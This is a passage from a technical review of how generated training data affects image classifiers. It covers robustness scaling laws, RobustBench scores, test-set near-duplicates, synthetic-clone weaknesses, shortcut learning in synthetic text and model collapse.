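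Some of the other results fit this explanation. In Ouyang and colleagues' theory, less data is needed when the generated classes lie further apart than the real ones, and Wang and colleagues' million images were those that a classifier had scored highest. But BigGAN's images were also easy to classify, even under attack, and they added only about a point and a half when Gowal and colleagues mixed them with real ones.

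## How large the gains from generated data are, and how they are measured

On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench, a WRN-70-16 trained only on real images has a robust accuracy of 30.03%. The same architecture reaches 34.64% with a million generated images and 42.66% with 50 million from a better generator. These networks also differ in training length and other settings, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed. Measuring each contribution requires a grid of training runs that vary network size, number of images and image quality separately.

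### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran such a grid on CIFAR-10. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven sources with FIDs between 35.54 and 1.65. Five of the sources were the diffusion model EDM run with different numbers of denoising steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54, and twenty gave 1.82. The networks saw almost every image only once, so longer runs used more new data.

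They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on the test set:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Image quality affects both $B'$ and $E'$. Bartoldson and colleagues define quality as $1/\mathrm{FID}$ and write the floor as $E' = \exp\big(\log E + \epsilon \log(1 + 1/\text{quality})\big)$, with the same form for $B'$ and an exponent $\zeta$. Since $1/\text{quality}$ is just the FID, these reduce to powers of $1 + \mathrm{FID}$:

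$$E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}.$$

In the fitted formula, the network-size term has $\alpha = 0.24$ and $A = 6.69$, the data term has $\beta = 0.23$ and $B = 9.89$, and the floor for perfect images is $E = 0.48$. The exponent $\epsilon$ is 0.16, and because it is positive, worse images raise the floor. The exponent $\zeta$ is −0.28, and because it is negative, worse images also shrink the part of the loss that more data can remove. For the largest network in the grid, with 316 million parameters, and 30 million images, the formula gives:

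| Part of the loss | FID 1.65 | FID 35.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Amount of data, $B'/D^{\beta}$ | 0.144 | 0.069 |
| Floor, $E'$ | 0.561 | 0.854 |
| Total | 0.766 | 0.984 |

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss $L$ to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks, $\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. The two total losses correspond to accuracies of about 68% and 52% under 40-step PGD, which usually gives figures about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack. Ten times as many images would raise accuracy by about 4.4 points for the good images and 2.1 points for the poor ones.

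The formula predicted the losses well for two image sources not used in the fitting, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76. It is less reliable at an FID of 35.54, because the fit became poor whenever the team included those images. The team therefore built a more complex formula in which low quality limits how much additional data can help. With this formula's constants, the two losses are about 0.77 and 1.15. Using ten times as many images would then lower the loss by only about 0.001 for the poor images, compared with 0.06 for the good ones.

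The law also helps developers divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training images. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The loss is lowest when network size and the number of images both grow roughly with the square root of the available compute. By this standard, the WRN-70-16 with which Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and reached 71.59%.

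### How much image quality matters

A smaller experiment found that robust accuracy changed abruptly with the quality of the generated images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, trained a network that redraws each picture to remove attacks before a large existing model classifies it. They trained this network on eight sets of 50,000 generated images. The sets came from the same DDPM generator and differed only in the sampling method and the number of denoising steps. They always trained the classifier's last layer on real labelled images. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD, and coverage as defined for the earlier comparison of generators.

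| Sampling method and steps | FID | Coverage of test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, 100 | 9.46 | 25.33% | 30.91% |
| Deterministic, 25 | 16.99 | 22.82% | 26.70% |
| Stochastic, 250 | 29.96 | 20.14% | 29.30% |
| Stochastic, 175 | 36.52 | 18.96% | 31.80% |
| Stochastic, 150 | 44.70 | 17.73% | 9.49% |
| Stochastic, 120 | 61.41 | 15.15% | 8.10% |
| Stochastic, 110 | 69.47 | 13.75% | 7.37% |
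| Stochastic, 100 | 76.47 | 12.56% | 7.40% |

Liu and colleagues fitted straight lines to these results and report that quality explains 70% to 76% of the variation, depending on the measure. But the points form two clusters, with a sharp drop in robustness between FIDs of 36.52 and 44.70. Within the better cluster, the set with the worst FID gave the highest robustness. This looks more like a threshold than a steady improvement, although eight points are too few to locate the threshold.

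The absolute figures may also be unreliable. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, where the pre-processor learned from real images, accuracy was 40.31% under 20-step PGD but 66.05% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack contains a stronger version of PGD, so it should have given the lower accuracy. Some of the attacks may not have worked properly against this defence.

The threshold doesn't apply to other methods. Gowal and colleagues' Gaussian smears had a much higher FID and still helped slightly, but most of the images their classifier trained on were real. Liu and colleagues trained the pre-processor on generated images instead of real ones. With real images, it reached 47.99% under the same 10-step attack, 16 points more than with any generated set.

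Images from a single generator also vary in quality. Sehwag and colleagues sorted 6 million DDPM images into ten equal groups by a robust discriminator's realism score, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group plus the real training set. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the most realistic group than with the least realistic.

### The best network and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues used their law to plan a larger run. They trained a WRN-94-16, with 366 million parameters, on 300 million different generated images, 100 million from each of their three best generators. They reused some of these to make 500 million training samples in all, and mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. They trained another network on 300 million generated images and no real ones, though the generators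 had learned from real images. It still reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, more than Wang and colleagues' record.

The 73.71% network ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The list doesn't include Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which reached 74.97%.

The scaling law predicts diminishing returns from further growth. With an unlimited network and unlimited images of perfect quality (an FID of 0), the floor is 0.48, which converts to a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%. With images at an FID of 1.65, the floor is 0.561 and the maximum is about 84%. These maximums are long extrapolations from networks that score around 70%, and they depend on the choice of formula. The more complex version has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, or a maximum of about 87%.

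Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images. This would take 25,000 H100 processors roughly 3,000 years, and by their compute formula it is about 700 million times the computing used for the 73.71% network. The estimate assumes today's training method and wide residual networks, and they conclude from it that progress will need better algorithms and architectures.

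### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could come from the test rather than the networks. The benchmark scores networks against the original labels, which stay correct only if a change of at most 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. To check whether this holds, three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 test images that the 73.71% network got wrong under AutoAttack, with no time limit.

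On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, 25 points lower than for the unaltered versions. If they also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the 90% ceiling from the scaling law. The finding that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this estimate.

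A stricter count puts the number of invalid images lower, at 727, or 7.3% of the test set. For this count, the team added GPT-4 as a rater and treated an image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. In the rest, the object was unrecognisable. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

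The study had only three raters, all of whom work on the project, and they misclassified some of the unaltered images. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and a few are hard to recognise even without an attack. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so the study doesn't measure how well people would classify images altered to fool them. Still, if even half of the 727 images are invalid, no network can score 100% on this test by correctly recognising what the images show.

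The problem may affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in training. Adversarial training would then teach the network to label something close to a dog as a horse. They give only one example and don't estimate how common such images are.

### Near-duplicates of the test images

All these CIFAR-10 scores come from the same 10,000 test images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that huge generated training sets give networks an unfair advantage on those images. They found that generated sets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training set does, and that networks gain most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on only a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness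 comparable to training on the full set. They conclude that networks effectively train on near-duplicates of test images and that benchmark scores may overstate robustness on new images.

However, Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 generators only on the 50,000 training images, so those generators had no test images to copy. Pan and colleagues themselves attribute the similarity to the random generation of very large sets. If someone draws a thousand times as many pictures from any distribution, the closest match to a given test picture will be closer, even if all the pictures are new photographs. Adversarial training makes a classifier's answers stable around each training image, so test images near many training images should benefit most. Good coverage would therefore produce both findings.

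The 1% experiment is harder to interpret because it selected generated images by their similarity to the test images, which brings information about the test set into training. The selected 1% of the 50 million images is still 500,000, ten times the size of the original training set. The experiment shows that most of the generated images are unnecessary for this particular test, but it doesn't show that the score from the full, unselected set is inflated. Sehwag and colleagues' results for their ten groups suggest that the selected images might also be so effective because images that look more like real photographs are more useful in general.

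Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that generated images are not mostly copies of training images. A generator that mostly copied its training images should match them more often than it matches test images. In their set with the lowest FID, 23.83% of generated images had their nearest neighbour among the training images and 23.65% had it among the test images. The two shares were within about a percentage point of each other in all eight sets. But these sets had only 50,000 images each, and near-duplicates of particular test images become more likely in sets of many millions.

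A new test set would help settle whether near-duplicates of test images in the generated sets have inflated robust accuracy. Once every generator and classifier was final, researchers would collect new photographs the way CIFAR-10's makers did and measure how far each network's robust accuracy falls. If near-duplicates have inflated the old scores, networks trained on generated images should lose more accuracy than networks trained only on real ones. If the generated images instead cover the distribution well, the losses should be similar, and the generated sets should contain matches as close to the new photographs as to the old test images.

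An easier experiment would split the existing test set in two, select the 1% of generated images closest to one half, train a network on them, and test it on both halves. A gain that appeared only on the half used for selection would be specific to the test images in that half. A network trained on a random 1% of the generated images would provide the baseline.

Testing on new photographs would also reveal a more ordinary kind of overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues chose their batch sizes and learning rates by accuracy on attacked test images, which can slightly inflate a network's accuracy on that test set, whatever data it was trained on.

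### Stronger attacks lower published scores

The RobustBench lists also show how much an attack designed for a particular defence can lower an AutoAttack score. One such defence, MeanSparse, is added to trained networks to suppress small variations in their internal features. The table compares three networks with and without it, using the RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Benchmark | Network | AutoAttack accuracy | Lowest known accuracy |
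|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between 1 and 2.1 points. The stronger attack used BPDA, which replaces a component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so that the attacker has a useful direction to follow. Under this attack, all three modified networks scored below their originals, which moved Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 back to first place on CIFAR-100.

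The gains from generated images have held up much better under later attacks. One such attack, MALT, lowered the CIFAR-100 score of that WRN-70-16 by only 0.01 points, and that of a smaller network trained on 50 million generated images by 0.06. Neither network has an unusual component that might hide gradients from an attacker. Attackers may also have put less effort into these networks because they have no specific mechanism to break.

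### The cost in clean accuracy

Leaderboards of robust models don't show how accurate the same networks would be without adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The baseline is the published accuracy of a normally trained network with the same architecture. About half of the models have no such published figure, so Bunzel used a related architecture for those. The gaps below are averages in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets.

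| Benchmark | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | −7.59 (96) | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 | −3.50 (20) | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | −17.47 (38) | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ limit 4/255 | −8.52 (30) | −8.52 (30) |

The CIFAR-100 average of −17.47 is probably too pessimistic, because its baseline appears to come from CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Bunzel reports that the leading CIFAR-100 network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the accuracy the paper gives for an ordinary WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The figure of −13.96 avoids this problem but covers just ten models.

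The averages also include networks from as early as 2018, and recent ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ limit average 93.65% clean accuracy. (According to one figure caption in the paper, no such model exceeds 64%, but the paper's tables list higher values.) Bunzel names the WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse as the leader, at 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust figure is the uncorrected AutoAttack score, which the stronger attack has since reduced to 73.10%. The model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier, though that classifier has a different architecture.

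Generated images appear to recover much of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses on CIFAR-10. Bunzel's baseline for WRN-70-16 is 95.34%, borrowed from the smaller WRN-40-8. The version trained adversarially on real images alone is about 10 points below this baseline, Gowal and colleagues' version with 100 million DDPM images is 6.6 points below, and Wang and colleagues' version with EDM images is 2.1 points below. The comparison somewhat favours the robust networks, because the baseline network was trained without generated images. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary network trained on the same generated images, which might also be more accurate.

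### What a single limit leaves untested

Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures resistance only to small changes to the test photographs. Improving it can weaken resistance to larger changes or to changes of another kind, as Huang and colleagues found when they tested a transformer with an $\ell_2$ attack. Two studies from 2026 examine which images robust networks assign to a class when the images differ more from the test photographs.

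Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times for each class and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

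where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a $d$ of about 10. For an ordinary network, the accepted images had about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. They argue that a set this large passes close to almost every picture, so a small change is enough to push a photograph of a dog into the network's "cat" set.

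In their sample of 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of $d$, but $d$ was about 250 even for the most robust. Most of the images the networks accepted looked like noise to people. Recognisable animals appeared only in a few classes of the most robust networks, such as horse, dog and deer for the RaWRN-70-16, where $d$ was between 80 and 140.

The correlation doesn't prove that a smaller set causes robustness. Some of the correlation may come from the 90% threshold. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident even about test images they classify correctly, so the same threshold selects a more extreme group of images for them than for ordinary networks.

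In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared how robust ImageNet networks and people classify pictures. They searched for BigGAN inputs that produced pictures two robust networks would confidently assign to different classes, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 of these pictures using pairs drawn from four networks, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

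Each network agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to split it from another network, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design partly explains the networks' scores. The two networks being compared always give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. But in Reznik and colleagues' simulations, a network that shared people's categories still scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

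They also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though with only 17 networks the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

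## When training on synthetic data leaves a model weaker

Many developers train ordinary classifiers on generated images without using adversarial training. These classifiers can be much easier to fool than ones trained on photographs.

### Classifiers trained only on generated images

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compares published models trained only on generated images, which it calls synthetic clones, with similar models trained on photographs. The main attack was 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255, a quarter of the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

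| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12% | 16.71% | 20.85% |
| ResNet50 clone | 1.2 million generated | 42.89% | 1.27% | 2.96% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78% | 20.45% | 26.64% |
| ViT-B clone | 16 million generated | 50.96% | 5.06% | 9.92% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.66% | 9.11% | 11.88% |
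| SynCLR (clone) | 600 million generated | 80.46% | 6.18% | 7.68% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27% | 6.31% | 9.24% |
| SynCLIP (clone) | 371 million generated | 55.11% | 2.02% | 3.67% |

MoCo v3 and SynCLR learn from images without labels, and Singh and colleagues then trained a final layer for each on real ImageNet photographs. CLIP and SynCLIP learn to match pictures with captions.

The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, because most of the clones were less accurate on clean images. This doesn't completely remove the effect of low accuracy, since a weak classifier may also have lower confidence on the images it gets right. But low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because SynCLR is more accurate than MoCo v3 on clean images and still keeps a smaller share of its accuracy under attack. Also, adding detailed captions to the prompts for the ViT-B clone's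 training images raised its clean accuracy from 51% to 60%, but the share it kept under a one-step attack stayed at 17%.

Training on photographs doesn't guarantee robustness either. MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of real photographs, kept only 1.98% of its clean accuracy, less than any of the clones.

The clones also did worse on everyday image damage such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Averaged over ten kinds of damage, the ViT-B clone classified 25.37% of images correctly, compared with 53.55% for the ViT-B trained on photographs. Singh and colleagues think this is because real photographs often contain such flaws, unlike generated images.

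The clones matched or beat the real-data models on some other measures. They relied more on shape and less on texture when classifying pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes. Earlier research had linked a preference for shape to better resistance to image damage, but these clones did not show that resistance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the generated textures may have been too uniform to be useful. SynCLR and SynCLIP were also fairly well calibrated, meaning their confidence roughly matched how often they were right. The supervised clones, ResNet50 and ViT-B, were less well calibrated than their real-data counterparts.

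The best-controlled comparison used CLIP models trained on 371 million images each, either all real, all generated or a mixture:

| Measure | Real | Generated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66% | 55% | 66% |
| Share kept under a one-step attack | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Share kept under image damage | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Preference for shape (higher is stronger) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

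Mixing in real images removed the weakness to attacks, but the mixture was no more robust than real images alone. Because the total number of images was fixed, the mixture contained fewer real ones, so generated images could replace some real images without reducing robustness. Adding more generated images didn't help when there were no real ones. The share of accuracy kept under attack was 5% with 64 million generated images and 4% with 371 million. With real images, it rose from 9% to 12% over the same range.

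### Why adversarial training gives the opposite result

Generated images made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust in adversarial training, and Huang and colleagues found gains on ImageNet too. The supervised clones differ from the CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways at once:

| | Supervised clones | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks during training | None | On every image |
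| What the generator learned from | Captioned images from the web | Usually the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images |
| Source of the labels | The class name in the prompt | A classifier's answer, or the class requested from a generator trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images |
| Usual test | 20-step PGD at 1/255 on ImageNet | AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |

Whether training includes attacks makes the largest difference. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained on the same photographs became robust only when training included attacks. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a classifier for changing its answer when a few pixel values change, so any resistance at 1/255 is a by-product of what it learned from its images. Photographs seem to provide more of this resistance than Stable Diffusion's pictures. In adversarial training, the classifier learns resistance directly from the attacks,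 and the generated images mainly keep it from memorising its training set.

The lack of photographs does not by itself explain the clones' weakness, because the CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on generated images was still very robust. Wrong labels alone are also an unlikely explanation, since generated images still helped Gowal and colleagues' models when about a quarter of the pseudo-labels were wrong. But those were a classifier's errors on CIFAR-10, and prompts can cause different labeling errors. For example, "crane" can produce a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

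The CLIP comparison shows that the source of the images matters even when the training method and the number of images stay the same, but not whether the cause is texture, variety, captions or something else. None of these studies trains the same network on the same text-to-image pictures both with and without attacks during training. To separate the effect of the images from the effect of the attacks, researchers could train four copies of a ViT-B, one for each combination of real or generated ImageNet pictures and training with or without attacks, and test them all the same way.

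There is some evidence that generated images can help ordinary training too. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added a million images from the diffusion model EDM to the real training images, without any adversarial training. They also tried style transfer, which repaints a picture with the textures of a painting, and TrivialAugment, which applies a random standard edit such as a rotation or colour change. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then on damaged ones:

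| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.43% / 48.84% | 61.95% / 24.61% |
| Generated images | 80.26% / 51.96% | 73.37% / 33.74% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.09% / 70.10% | 68.10% / 44.41% |
| All three | 82.40% / 71.56% | 73.07% / 48.00% |

Generated images improved every figure in the table, alone and when added to the other two methods, but Siedel and colleagues did not test attacks.

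On CIFAR-100, adding generated images to the other two methods raised accuracy on damaged images by only 1.46 points. The results are the best of three runs, so some of that gain may be chance. The gains on TinyImageNet were larger, but the generator had been trained on all of ImageNet, as it had in Wang and colleagues' best TinyImageNet result.

### Better-looking pictures can be worse training data

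The clones that Singh and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, and image generators have improved since. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) checked whether newer generators also make better training data. They used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to produce 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on each set, and tested it on real photographs.

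A classifier trained on real images reached 73.0% accuracy. When the training images were instead generated using class names as prompts, newer generators tended to give lower accuracy. The same decline appeared in object detection, where a model has to draw a box around each object. Average precision, out of 100, was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 with pictures from Qwen-Image (2025). The newer generators follow prompts more closely and make more attractive pictures, but their pictures of a class resemble each other too much. A classifier trained on photographs recognises these pictures easily, yet training on them gives poor results on photographs.

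Detailed captions restored some of the variety, especially for the newer models. However, Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote those captions from real photographs, which a developer who needs synthetic data may not have. Captions also did little for fine texture, partly because of the compression step that many of these generators use. When the team passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor and trained classifiers on the results, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

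Siedel and colleagues' results also suggest that texture is part of the problem. Repainting 40% to 50% of the generated CIFAR-100 images with style transfer made them less realistic by the usual measure, FID, which rose from 3.32 to between 9.55 and 13.06. Yet accuracy on clean and damaged images peaked at those proportions. The researchers think style transfer helps because it replaces flawed textures and keeps the shapes, which the generator gets right.

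Neither team tested attacks, so their results explain the clones' low accuracy better than their low robustness.

### What synthetic test scores can hide

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) studies how much a classifier's results on synthetic and real data can differ. If the generator covers the whole real distribution without making any part of it far too rare, adding synthetic data improves accuracy on real data at about the same rate as adding real data would. If the generator misses part of the real distribution, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic data and wrong on everything the generator misses, which no test on synthetic data can detect.

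They built such a classifier deliberately. Four recent generators recreated photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, and the team trained a network on the generated images with correct labels and the real images with inverted ones. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. This was possible because networks can tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly.

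Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce this classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures on generated images in the ordinary way, those that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones. For the generator with the strongest relationship between the two, the error rate on generated images explained 92% of the variation in the error rate on real images.

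They also proved a guarantee for classifiers whose scores can't change too quickly. Let the sign of $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer, and let $L_f$ be the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. If $f(x)$ is 2 and $L_f$ is 0.5, the answer can't change within 4 units of $x$. The same reasoning applies to the true log-odds $f^*$ of the two classes, with its own limit $L^*$. Around each synthetic example that the classifier gets right, the safe distance is

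$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

The classifier's error rate on real data exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the probability that a real example lies outside all of these safe regions. Adversarial training also discourages rapid changes around each training image, which may help its results carry over from generated images to real ones. Odunlami and colleagues did not test this.

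### More data or better data

A developer who can generate images easily might hope to make up for their flaws with volume. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often colour shifts, geometric overlays, image damage and similar changes made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly before.

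Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.16 percentage points in this failure rate. But larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size accounted for 12.53. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the failure rate by about 2 points. The split between the two factors is uncertain because the fit used only 36 models.

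The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images were nearly as robust. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the image selection, though the models also differ in training method. Their study did not compare real with synthetic data or use gradient-based attacks, so it provides only indirect evidence about the clones.

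### Shortcuts in synthetic text

Language models can learn shortcuts that work on most examples but fail on unusual ones. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic text to reinforce these shortcuts, because a generator that relies on a shortcut may write examples that fit it.

They tested this on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A common shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and the second is "The judge thanked the lawyer". MultiNLI is a general collection of such pairs, and HANS is a test set designed to catch models that use such shortcuts.

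The experiment had three steps:

1. Train classifiers based on the language model Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MultiNLI, from no examples to 391,722.
2. Train another Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI to write new labelled pairs.
3. Train each classifier further on up to 73,080 of these pairs, or on the same number of original ones, and test it on MultiNLI and HANS.

Zhang and Pavlick expected scores to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS, but this pattern was clear only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 examples. The classifier that had started with all 391,722 also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, original data helped accuracy on HANS more than synthetic data did, or hurt it less.

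The effect may have been weak because the word-overlap shortcut was hardly more reliable in the synthetic pairs than in MultiNLI. Complete word overlap was more than twice as common in the synthetic pairs, but it was more common under every label. Of the synthetic pairs with complete overlap, 92% had the label "implies", compared with 90% in MultiNLI.

Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set in which every "implies" pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Classifiers trained on it fell towards zero accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Synthetic text can therefore do serious harm when its labels follow a shortcut closely, but unfiltered output from this generator did not cause such harm. The study covers one task and a model from 2023. HANS is also a fixed test set, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who searches for new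 failures.

### Repeated training on a model's own output

In all these experiments, a generator trained mostly on real data produces training data for another model in a single round. Model collapse is the decline that can follow when successive generators train on the output of earlier ones.

Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and a very simple generator copies the frequencies in a sample of 100 sentences. The sample has a 90% chance of containing no such sentence. In that case, the generator never produces one, and neither does any later generator trained only on its output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the end point of such a loop, in which the model always gives the same output. Earlier warning signs include less varied wording and worse results on rare subjects.

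How much synthetic data weakens a model depends on whether it replaces the older data or is added to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose from one generation to the next. When they kept the original stories and added each new batch, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment contained no human writing. With face-image generators, keeping the old data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses still disappeared.

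For linear regression, the difference can be worked out exactly. Each generation fits a line to noisy data and then produces new noisy data from that line. If the new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error. If all the data is kept, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so its noise shifts the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The table measures the total in multiples of the first model's error:

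| Training data for each generation | Error after $n$ generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$ | 10 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | about $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ | about 2.9 |
| All data so far | at most $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ | at most about 1.5 |

The first two sums grow without limit, the second very slowly. The third never exceeds about 1.64.

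*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* defines it as extra error compared with training on real data alone. A model whose extra error never grows can therefore meet the second definition but not the first.

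Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the worst predictions unrealistically assume developers throw away all their real data, and that losing rare cases is the more serious danger. Schaeffer also worked on the experiments with accumulated data, so the paper is not an independent assessment of them.

The eight definitions cover error on real data, changes in the distribution of outputs, and the benefit of additional data, but none concerns attacks. Losing rare cases could plausibly weaken adversarial training, since Gowal and colleagues got more robust classifiers from generators that covered more of the test images. However, their comparison did not involve repeated training.

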